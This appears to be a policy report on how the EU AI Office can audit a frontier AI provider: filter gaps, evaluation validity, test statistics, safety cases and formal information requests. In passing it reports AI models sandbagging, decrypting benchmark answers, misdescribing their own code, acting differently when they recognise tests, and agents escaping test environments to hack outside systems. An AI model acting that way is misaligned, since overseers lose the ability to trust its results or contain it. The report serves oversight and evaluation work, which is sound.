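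The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no alerts to review. To a manager, the records would have looked the same if nobody had misused the platform. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably have got hired by one of those firms.

When Anthropic found the gap, it had a model search the old conversations. The model marked 1,197 as high-risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. This is fairly reassuring, although Anthropic ran the search itself, using its own model.

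Full compliance with Appendix 4 would not have prevented this. The appendix requires background checks for people who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights, but these contractors could only use the model. Anthropic also had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, in February 2026.

An auditor could have found the gap simply by comparing the number of exchanges with the number of filter scores for each route to the model. The contractor platforms would have had millions of exchanges and no scores. But the auditor has to compile the list of routes from billing or network records, because a list taken from the provider's risk assessment would have left out the platforms the provider had overlooked.

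### Whether a well-run company has a safer model

Security and internal organisation are easier to check than a filter's strength because the auditor can settle many of the questions from existing records, without predicting what attackers will invent. For example, records can show whether a former employee's account is still open, or whether an incident report arrived on day four or day nine.

That advantage shrinks at the higher security levels. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would stop everyone to thinking that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND calls it "challenging and even controversial" to judge whether a real system meets a given level, and says its benchmarks are not a compliance regime.

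The more basic limit is that auditing a company well doesn't test its model. Even if Tarn's register is complete, its risk officer is independent and its incident reports arrive on time, 5% of the groups that try to misuse the model still get past the safeguards in the earlier calculation. The audit supports Tarn's assumption that nobody will steal the weights, but it doesn't change the 5%. UK AISI's tests have shown that experts can jailbreak models released by companies with large security teams.

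Careless companies are arguably more likely to have unsafe models, which would make process failures a useful warning. For security, there is good evidence that process failures lead directly to harm. RAND describes how the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in software on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. Criminals using the SamSam ransomware made a reported $5.9 million, partly by exploiting flaws that were several years old. Regular software updates, which are listed in Appendix 4, address this weakness.

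For safeguards around the model, the evidence is thinner but points the same way. Anthropic concluded from its eleven-month gap that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In at least one other incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which for about two weeks let them use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. An official who finds one such failure therefore has good reason to look closely at neighbouring systems. The evidence is weakest for the model's own behaviour, because nobody seems to have measured whether companies with better internal controls train models that are harder to jailbreak or have better values.

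Comparing companies by their known failures would also be unfair to those that disclose more. Most of what is public about Anthropic's lapses comes from its own reports, and The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable about its safeguards. Zvi would have expected mistakes at least as bad and came away with a slightly better opinion of the company. The AI Office can avoid this bias by asking every provider how much traffic on each route to the model ran without a filter in the past year.

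## What tests can and cannot show

Tarn's estimate that 5% of groups get past the filter has to come from tests. Specialists call these tests evaluations, and they range from multiple-choice questions to months of attacks by experts. Researchers often describe the methods as immature, by which they can mean several separate weaknesses. Some of these make a model look safer than it is, and others make it look more dangerous.

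### What the Code asks of a test

Appendix 3.1 of the European Commission's Code requires the evaluations in a full risk assessment to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Suppose testers send 500 dangerous requests to Tarn's filter and it blocks 490, or 98%. The result has internal validity if that figure is correct for those requests, with no scoring errors and no overlap between the test and the filter's training data. It has external validity if the requests are representative of what real attackers would send. It is reproducible if the AI Office would also get about 98% using the same data, code and settings.

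The standard requires results to be "as accurate as scientifically possible" and techniques to be at least state of the art, so Tarn could comply fully and still have a test too weak to settle the question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. More models can now distinguish tests from real use or exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

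### Weak elicitation

A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most it can do. Testers reword the task and add worked examples. They give the model more computing time to reason, tools such as web search, and several attempts at each task. They can also fine-tune it on similar tasks, and they use a helpful-only version so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability.

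Any of these steps can change the result a lot. If a model solves a task in 10% of independent attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains on complex problems when models have more computing power for intermediate steps. A test without search would also miss what O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could do when given a relevant abstract.

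A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of UK AISI's findings by the law firm CMS, reports that some models can sandbag when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet of models doing so spontaneously.

Appendix 3.2 requires testers to minimise both problems. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the provider's risk scenarios, and give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. Tarn's choice of scenarios therefore affects the tests as well. Testers can stop at clever prompts and repeated attempts if the scenarios cover only biology graduates using Tarn's app, but they have to try retraining the model if the scenarios include a team that steals the weights.

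The best available remedy is for testers to increase their effort in stages and report the score at each stage. If the score was still rising when they stopped, the final score is a minimum. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of what the model can do, although a technique nobody tried could still raise it.

### Tests that measure something else

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and those tasks may measure less than its name suggests. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models, and many lacked a clear definition of what they were supposed to measure. The multiple-choice biology test used in the filtering experiments, for example, measures knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone needs to make a weapon. Test-takers can also gain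 points on it by picking the longest answer.

Models can also get the right answers without doing the task being tested. BrowseComp is a benchmark for finding obscure information on the web, and its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A high score would then overstate the model's ability to search.

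Errors in the test itself can instead make a model look less capable than it is. UK AISI once misconfigured a cyber test so that nobody could solve it, and a failing score would have looked like a lack of ability. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI now uses a monitor to count cheating, but treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

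People usually find these faults by reading the transcripts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. After skimming them, peralice at first blamed the grader, because the model's explanations seemed honest. A closer look showed that the explanations misdescribed the model's own code. For Tarn, a sensible check would be to have biologists read a sample of answers that the grader marked harmless.

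### Results that nobody can repeat

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same test can give different scores. With 100 questions and a true score of 50%, chance can move the result by ten points either way. A model's score can also differ depending on whether testers compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers or have it write one out, as Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*.

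Raza and colleagues propose a framework for checking the tests themselves. Every score would come with a confidence interval and a record of the settings, and heavy contamination, meaning that the model has already seen much of the test material, would void a benchmark. They have not yet validated the framework in practice.

Providers have a good reason not to publish tests about biological weapons. The Code therefore lets them show that their results are reproducible by giving the AI Office secure access to enough of the data, code, test environment and elicitation methods. This works only if the provider has kept the version of the model it tested.

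### Models that recognise a test

Most tests look artificial, and models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in later experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when the awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) also reports that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

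Peralice tried a simple version of this experiment. In a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took it 34% of the time. After peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

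Evaluators cannot treat test results as a best case, because models that recognize a test do not always behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent on a long task meets a warning or restriction and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

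An evaluator can't correct a score for evaluation awareness by adding or subtracting a standard amount. The effect has to be measured for each model, and providers don't always report it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of automated audits, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

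The most promising remedy is to test models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took anonymised ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. They then predicted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. Models recognised these conversations as tests about as rarely as they do real traffic. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of disallowed content later changed by at least half, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts.

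The simulation's estimates of the actual rates were less dependable. One form of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 responses instead of 1.7. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce. Across all 20 categories, the simulation's estimates were on average no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

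Outside evaluators can use public conversations instead of private logs. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 public conversations, and Williams and colleagues found the resulting predictions weaker but still informative. The method works much better for common misbehaviour than for rare attacks. In the earlier example, 100 of Tarn's 10 million daily conversations were dangerous, so a random sample of 100,000 would contain about one dangerous conversation.

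It is hard to check how realistic a test is. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that any measure of whether a model can tell tests from real use has to be validated with data from real use, which evaluators lack before release. Evaluators can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but this source is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from UK AISI, finds that some of the properties that make AI agents possible to oversee are weakening faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

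A model's ability to recognize tests is a greater problem for claims about its own conduct than for claims about Tarn's filter, a separate program that only scores text. But if a prompt looks like a test, the model may refuse more often, which makes the filter look better than it is unless testers measure the model's refusals and the filter's performance separately.

### Tests that go out of date

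Only four days before the Fable 5.2 experiment, Peralice had written that models often don't stop cheating when it is obvious that they are in a test. Findings rarely become outdated that quickly, but a new model version, a new tool or a newly published attack can invalidate a result within months. Benchmarks also stop being useful for comparing the leading models once they all score near the maximum.

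Appendix 3.3 requires providers to consider the probability that a mitigation's effectiveness will change. Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 allows lighter tests that need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, so the most recent evidence about a model may also be the least rigorous. Tarn could reduce this problem by recording the conditions of each test, such as the model version, available tools and known attack methods, and repeating the test when one of them changes. It could also keep some test questions private and replace them regularly.

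### Studies with too few people

The estimate that Tarn's model adds 0.1 percentage points to a group's chance of success would ideally come from a human uplift study. Such a study compares people using the model on a stand-in task with people using ordinary sources such as the web. These studies are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small.

Suppose 8 of 20 people succeed with the model and 4 of 20 without it. Even if the model made no difference and everyone had a 30% chance of succeeding, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in more than a fifth of such studies. The 95% confidence interval for the model's effect runs from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 48. A study needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 40%, and about 1,100 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from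 20% to 25%.

A small study that finds "no significant effect" may therefore have missed a dangerous one. Providers could get better evidence by funding larger studies together and stating beforehand how much uplift would worry them. Tarn should then report whether the confidence interval excludes that amount. If it doesn't, a provider can still act cautiously. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

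### What zero failures prove

Suppose testers draw dangerous requests at random from those the filter will face, score every result correctly, and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding no failures in 300 trials therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, when a test finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

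| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Failures per million dangerous requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% (one in 2,000) | 6,000 | 500 |
| 0.005% (one in 20,000) | 60,000 | 50 |

The last two rows give the rates at which 5% and 0.5% of groups would get through if each group sent 100 requests. At that volume, Tarn's 1,000 groups would send a million dangerous requests in ten years, and with a failure rate of 0.1%, 1,000 of those requests would succeed. If testers saw one failure, they would need about 470 trials instead of 300 to support a limit of 1%.

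Tarn could instead test whole groups, which would come closer to measuring what it wants to know. To rule out a success rate above 5%, about 60 groups would all have to fail. To rule out a rate above 0.5%, about 600 would. If each group worked for several weeks, as in Tarn's scenario, the larger study would be impractical.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Automated trials are often not independent. If a program produces 3,000 requests by rewording 30 questions, the results may contain little more information than 30 trials would, because a filter that recognises one version of a question will probably recognise most of the others.

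Attackers deliberately violate both conditions. They choose their requests rather than drawing them at random, and each attempt depends on the previous ones because they notice which wording got further, change it and try again. They also share what works. A filter might stop 99.99% of a random sample and still have one weakness that works nearly every time. The measured failure rate is tiny before anyone finds that weakness, but the rate for everyone who knows the method could then be close to 100% until Tarn fixes it.

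Anthropic's testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on its latest classifiers. That figure describes how hard the search was for those testers, and it does not mean that each request from an attacker has a 1 in 198,000 chance of succeeding.

### Why a failure proves more than a pass

One repeatable attack proves that a safeguard can fail, and one properly checked demonstration proves that a model has a capability. When a test finds no problem, the safeguard may be strong, but it is also possible that the testers were weak, that the model detected the test and behaved differently, or that the test measured something else.

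A clean test result is more reassuring if the testers were likely to find any serious weakness that existed. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that Tarn's filter has one. If the testers would find such a weakness 80% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 17%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 44%. Tarn could estimate the testers' detection rate by secretly planting known weaknesses in a test version of the filter and counting how many they find.

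The asymmetry is less clear-cut for how a model tends to behave. The six models Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use, so bad behaviour in an artificial scenario proves that a model can behave that way, but not that it often will. A proven failure also doesn't by itself make the residual risk unacceptable. An attack that takes experts a month and yields vague answers matters much less than one that anyone can copy from a forum.

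### How far expert red-teaming helps

Skilled red-teamers adapt as real attackers do, so their results don't depend on treating attacks as random draws. Their measurements, such as FAR.AI's cost estimates and UK AISI's times to a jailbreak, let people rank safeguards, at least against the attacks tried. They also show roughly how much money or time an attack would take someone with the testers' skill and access.

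The most certain of these numbers, however, come from tests in which the safeguard failed. Breaking a safeguard in seven hours proves that seven hours can be enough. Long testing that doesn't break the safeguard is harder to interpret. Nobody got all eight target answers from Anthropic's latest classifiers in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. If testers of that skill find a complete method at a constant average rate, the zero-failure calculation gives 95% confidence that they find no more than one per 580 hours. At that maximum rate, one equally skilled person working for a 16-hour weekend would have about a 3% chance of success. Four such people working full time for a month, or about 640 hours in total, would have about a 67% chance.

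The true chances may be far lower, but 1,736 hours of testing can't establish that. The tests are good evidence that a lone expert would fail in a weekend, but they provide little evidence about whether a patient team of experts would. Tarn's four graduates are probably less skilled than professional red-teamers, so similar results for Tarn's filter would suggest that the graduates would rarely succeed, as long as nobody publishes a working method.

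The regulator then mainly needs to establish how skilled the testers are. Appendix 3.4 suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. None of these shows that someone is good at breaking safeguards. A record of success against comparable systems is better evidence. UK AISI has such a record, so if its team failed to break a model's safeguards, that would be much stronger evidence that they work than the same result from testers who have never broken any.

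## Examining the provider's documents

Most of what the AI Office knows about a provider's tests comes from the provider's own account. A desk review, in which officials examine that account without using the model, costs far less than new tests. It can reveal a missing test or a conclusion that doesn't follow, but officials can't tell from documents alone whether the provider's claims are true.

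### Collecting the file

An official reviewing Tarn starts with its Framework, its Model Report and raw samples of what the model did in tests. Providers submit documents related to their obligations through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission says protects their confidentiality and authenticity.

The official needs the version of the Framework that applied when Tarn decided to release the model. Under Measure 1.3, each update comes with a version number, a date and a changelog giving the reasons for the change. If, in the month before launch, Tarn raised its limit from 0.01 to 0.05 expected events a year, the changelog should explain why. Tarn must also have confirmed its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market.

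The regulator next checks that nothing is missing from the Framework. METR's template can serve as a checklist, because it marks which passages derive from the Code, which from Californian law and which from neither. It also leaves gaps for the company to fill, such as the reasons for testing at particular points in development. A Framework that repeats the template's wording without giving those reasons is incomplete, even if it has every heading.

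For the Model Report, the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's edition supplies the checklist:

| Measure | What the provider must supply | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | The model's design, abilities and uses; the versions on the market and how their risks and mitigations differ; how the provider intends the model to behave | A version for vetted customers with no account of its own mitigations |
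| 7.2 | A detailed justification for accepting the risks, including safety margins; the conditions under which it would lapse; how the provider decided to proceed | Conditions too vague for anyone to tell whether they have occurred |
| 7.3 | Risk scenarios and estimates; a comparison of the risk with mitigations and with the model fully elicited; all relevant test results and methods; random samples; mitigations and their limits; development plans for the next six months | A score with no description of the elicitation |
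| 7.4 | Available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons for using no external evaluator | The provider's summary in place of the evaluator's report |
| 7.5 | Developments that change the wider risk, such as model reasoning that people can no longer easily read | No mention of a major new training method |
| 7.6 | An updated report when something materially undermines the justification, and in most cases every six months for the most capable models | New tools for the model since the last update |
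| 7.7 | Access to the report, normally by release, and to updates within five business days | Redactions that no national security law requires |

The lapse conditions in Measure 7.2 are useful to an authority only if they are specific. The AI Office can check whether and when "anyone obtains answers to more than half of our target questions with a single method", but it can't check a condition like "if the risk changes significantly". Once a lapse condition occurs, Tarn has to update its report under Measure 7.6. If Tarn deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before it puts the changed model on the market.

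Measure 7.3 requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to see what kind of test it was, for example whether the "dangerous requests" were realistic, but too few to check the scoring. If the grader wrongly marked 2% of answers as harmless, five samples would have only about a 10% chance of including such an error. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and it should request the full list of test runs and choose which ones to inspect.

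### Following each risk to a test

With the file complete, the official traces every risk scenario to a mitigation, and every mitigation to a test of that mitigation against that scenario. For Tarn, the result might look like this:

| Scenario | Mitigation | Test in the Model Report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four graduates ask direct questions in the app | Filter | 500 dangerous requests sent through the app | None in the tracing; the quality of the test is a separate question |
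| The same graduates spread their questions over several weeks | Account monitoring | None | No evidence that reviewers would connect the questions |
| A user reaches the model through a customer's product | Filter | The same 500 requests | The test did not cover this route |
| A well-funded team steals the weights | Security controls | A penetration test over the internet | No test of insiders or bribery |

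A report can contain dozens of test results and still have gaps like these, since providers tend to test what is easiest to test. The official can also trace from tests to claims. If Tarn's engineers ran a test that supports no claim in the report, the official should find out whether Tarn left it out because the result was bad. Measure 7.3 requires all results relevant to understanding the risks, so Tarn may not report only the favourable ones.

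### Claims without evidence

Next, the official marks whether each claim rests on a measurement, an expert's judgement, a promise about future conduct, or nothing. Suppose Tarn writes that "extensive red-teaming confirmed the filter's robustness". To assess that claim, the official would need to know how many testers took part, how they had performed against other systems, how many hours they spent, which version they attacked, what counted as a success, and how often they succeeded. Numbers can be unsupported too. Unless Tarn shows how it derived its figure of 1,000 serious attempts a year, that figure is no better supported than the word "many".

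Follow-up questions work best when Tarn can answer them with a record that already exists. If the official asks whether its monitoring is effective, Tarn will answer with an essay. A better request is for a list of every account that its filter flagged three times in September, with the date on which someone reviewed each one, because Tarn then has to produce data or admit that it has none. The official can also ask for a list of every test of the filter since development began, including unfinished ones, and compare it with the tests in the Model Report. The record-keeping duty in Measure 10.1 supports such requests.

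### Safety cases

A safety case organises the whole argument so that a reader can see which evidence supports which conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In the simplest kind, the provider argues that the model is incapable of causing the harm. Tarn can't argue this because its own tests found that the model could help cause it. It has to argue instead that its mitigations keep the risk low enough. The Code requires a detailed justification but not this format.

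Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote such an argument for an imaginary company much like Tarn. Its model refuses dangerous requests, and the company adds input and output filters, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks, and daily repairs. The top-level claim is that the model does not raise a certain class of risk above a set threshold. Beneath it are sub-claims, each with its own evidence. These are the main ones, in simplified form:

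| Sub-claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| The model can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
| The test requests represent what those novices would ask | Experts' assessment |
| The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in for the real ones | A comparison of the two, plus experts' assessment |
| The red-teamers are more competent than the novices, and at least as well equipped | Hiring records, large payments for success, and access to information about the safeguards |
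| The calculation does not understate the risk | Experts' assessment |
| The company will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Written policy |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written policy, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove them |

Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests while the company records how long each success takes. They aren't banned during the test, but each ban they would have received adds time to their score. A separate team determines how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to regain access after a ban. The result is a curve showing how much effort it takes to obtain a given number of answers.

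The company then converts this effort into risk. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model gets *Q* answers per day, and evading the safeguards for *r* answers takes an extra *E*(*r*) days. With the safeguards, the novice needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the chance of success that *r*/*Q* days would give without them. Fewer people will persist that long. The expected annual harm is the number of attempts per year, multiplied by the damage per success and by the average chance of success, which depends on how long people will keep trying. The model's contribution is this figure minus the harm expected if the model did not exist.

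In a simplified version for Tarn, each of the 1,000 groups would need 30 days with an unprotected model, and the safeguards add another 60. A group that lasts the full 90 days gains 0.1 percentage points in its chance of success, and one that gives up earlier gains nothing. If 1% of the groups would last 90 days, Tarn can expect 1,000 × 1% × 0.1% = 0.01 events a year, which is its limit. If 5% would, it can expect 0.05, five times the limit, even though the red-team results are the same.

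This calculation looks like the weakest part of the argument, although Clymer and colleagues do not identify one. Its inputs include how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do, and these estimates rest mainly on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They recommend cautious assumptions, but warn that too much caution produces false alarms and burdens companies unnecessarily. An official should therefore ask Tarn to redo the calculation with less favourable inputs and see at what point the conclusion changes.

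The sub-claim that the safeguards will stay in place is easier to overlook. The example supports it only with the company's own policy and the argument that an outsider is unlikely to remove them. Neither would have prevented Anthropic's eleven-month gap, which came from a software setting. A safety case needs evidence from the running service to rule out that kind of failure.

A reasonable-looking step in comparing tested and real safeguards can hide an assumption. In the example, the company repairs known weaknesses every 24 hours in real use, but during the test it repairs them every 24 hours or after three successful requests, whichever comes first. This could make the test harder for red-teamers than real use is for an attacker. The paper still treats the change as cautious, because experts judge that novices would gain nothing from more than three answers a day. If that judgement is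 wrong, the test overstates the protection.

Whether a month is enough for repairs also depends on the type of attack. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing after release, and with their example figures the risk took three months to cross the threshold. That leaves enough time if an attack requires weeks of questions, but not if someone can do serious damage with a handful of answers. They acknowledge that their approach probably would not work in the second case.

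The format mainly helps a regulator by making it easy to see which part of the argument an objection applies to. An official who doubts that the red-teamers were skilled enough can see which conclusions depend on their skill. But a tidy structure can also make a weak argument look rigorous, so a sensible first check is to count how many branches end in "expert assessment". In this example, most do, at least partly.

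### Compliance dialogues

The AI Office began technical compliance dialogues in 2025, a year before it could enforce the rules, and the European Commission intended to intensify the dialogues after August 2026. Mätzler describes the supervision in that first year as very cooperative.

Dialogue works well when neither side is sure of the answer to a question, such as how to measure a filter's strength. Engineers can explain a puzzling result in minutes, and a company may discuss a weakness more openly if it doesn't expect a penalty. But a regulator can't easily base a later decision on an informal explanation if the provider changes its account.

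A regulator can use a formal request to hold a provider to its answers, and the European Commission's *Article 91* sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers submit it. A panel of independent scientific experts can also ask the Commission to send a request on the panel's behalf. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before a request is sent. For Tarn, officials could use a dialogue to learn what records exist and then formally request the important ones.

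### The first formal requests

Reports give different dates for the first requests because they describe different events. The AI Office sent the requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed them in an interview published two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, dates Virkkunen's LinkedIn post to the weekend of 29–30 August and the Commission's public announcement to 1 September.

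*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Euractiv, the requests to this group were about copyright, and went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. Only some providers of the most advanced models received safety questions. Virkkunen said that others did not need them because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months.

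The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how providers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by an AI
- how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

These are three sensible places to start, because access logs, contracts and staff records should already contain much of the answer. None of these starting points directly concerns how well a filter works, which would be much harder to judge from a written answer.

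The Commission did not name the recipients of its requests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The cases are Anthropic's three test incidents and one at OpenAI, where an agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office sent formal requests after judging those documents insufficient. A request is a preliminary step and does not mean the Commission has found a violation. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

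The law may limit what the AI Office can ask about such incidents. Constantin reports that lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. But the Commission's guidelines, as METR quotes them, require risk assessment throughout a model's life, which they count from the start of its main pretraining run. If the lawyers are right, a provider could refuse to explain how it contains an unreleased model, although the incidents suggest that some of the risk arises before release.

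Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company then risks a fine if it doesn't answer. Even complete answers would give the AI Office only the provider's own account, though the provider would now face legal consequences for misleading the office.

### Laws that bind companies to their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike the EU's voluntary Code, it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

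*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes differences in scope between SB 53 and EU law. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its categories of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterparts in EU law. Neither SB 53's reporting duties nor the Code's incident deadlines cover near misses.

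New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

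This approach makes a regulator's job easier because officials only have to check whether the company kept its published commitments, not decide what level of risk is acceptable. But a company can then reduce its legal exposure by promising less. When Anthropic dropped its broader commitment in February 2026, a law of this kind would have required it to publish its reasons, not to keep the commitment.

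Vague wording can also cause disputes over what a provider has committed to. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A regulator reviewing a framework should therefore ask the company to state exactly what triggers each commitment before a dispute arises.

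When a company operates in both jurisdictions, officials can also compare its Californian and EU documents. Schwab and colleagues describe the argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents for each market. If Tarn's Californian framework names a risk or mitigation that its EU documents leave out, the AI Office can ask Tarn about the discrepancy.

### Whether companies keep their commitments

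In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about promises made to the White House in 2023. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure the compliance that is visible in public documents. A zero for security may mean that a company had poor security or that it kept good security private, and some secrecy about defences is reasonable. Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. During Anthropic's eleven-month gap, anyone relying on them would have credited the company with filters that were not running everywhere. The AI Office can do better than such a study because it can request the private records,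 but it still has to compare them with what the model and its safeguards do.

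## Testing the model under official powers

The AI Office can test Tarn's model to find out whether Tarn's documents match what the model does. It can demand the access it needs, including kinds that providers normally keep for their own engineers. But a good test also needs a precise claim to check, skilled testers and many hours of work.

### When the Commission may evaluate a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes. One is to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information collected under Article 91 is insufficient. The other is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after the panel of independent scientific experts has issued a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The AI Office can use this second power only on models with systemic risk, but it doesn't have to request documents first.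 In both cases, it must consult the AI Board.

The AI Office could evaluate Tarn's model to check compliance if Tarn claimed that its filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests and then failed to produce the scored answers. It could also investigate the risk if researchers published an attack that worked on several companies' filters, even if Tarn had answered every question well.

The procedure resembles the one for information requests, including the option of a structured dialogue first, but the regulator must also state its reasons for requesting access.

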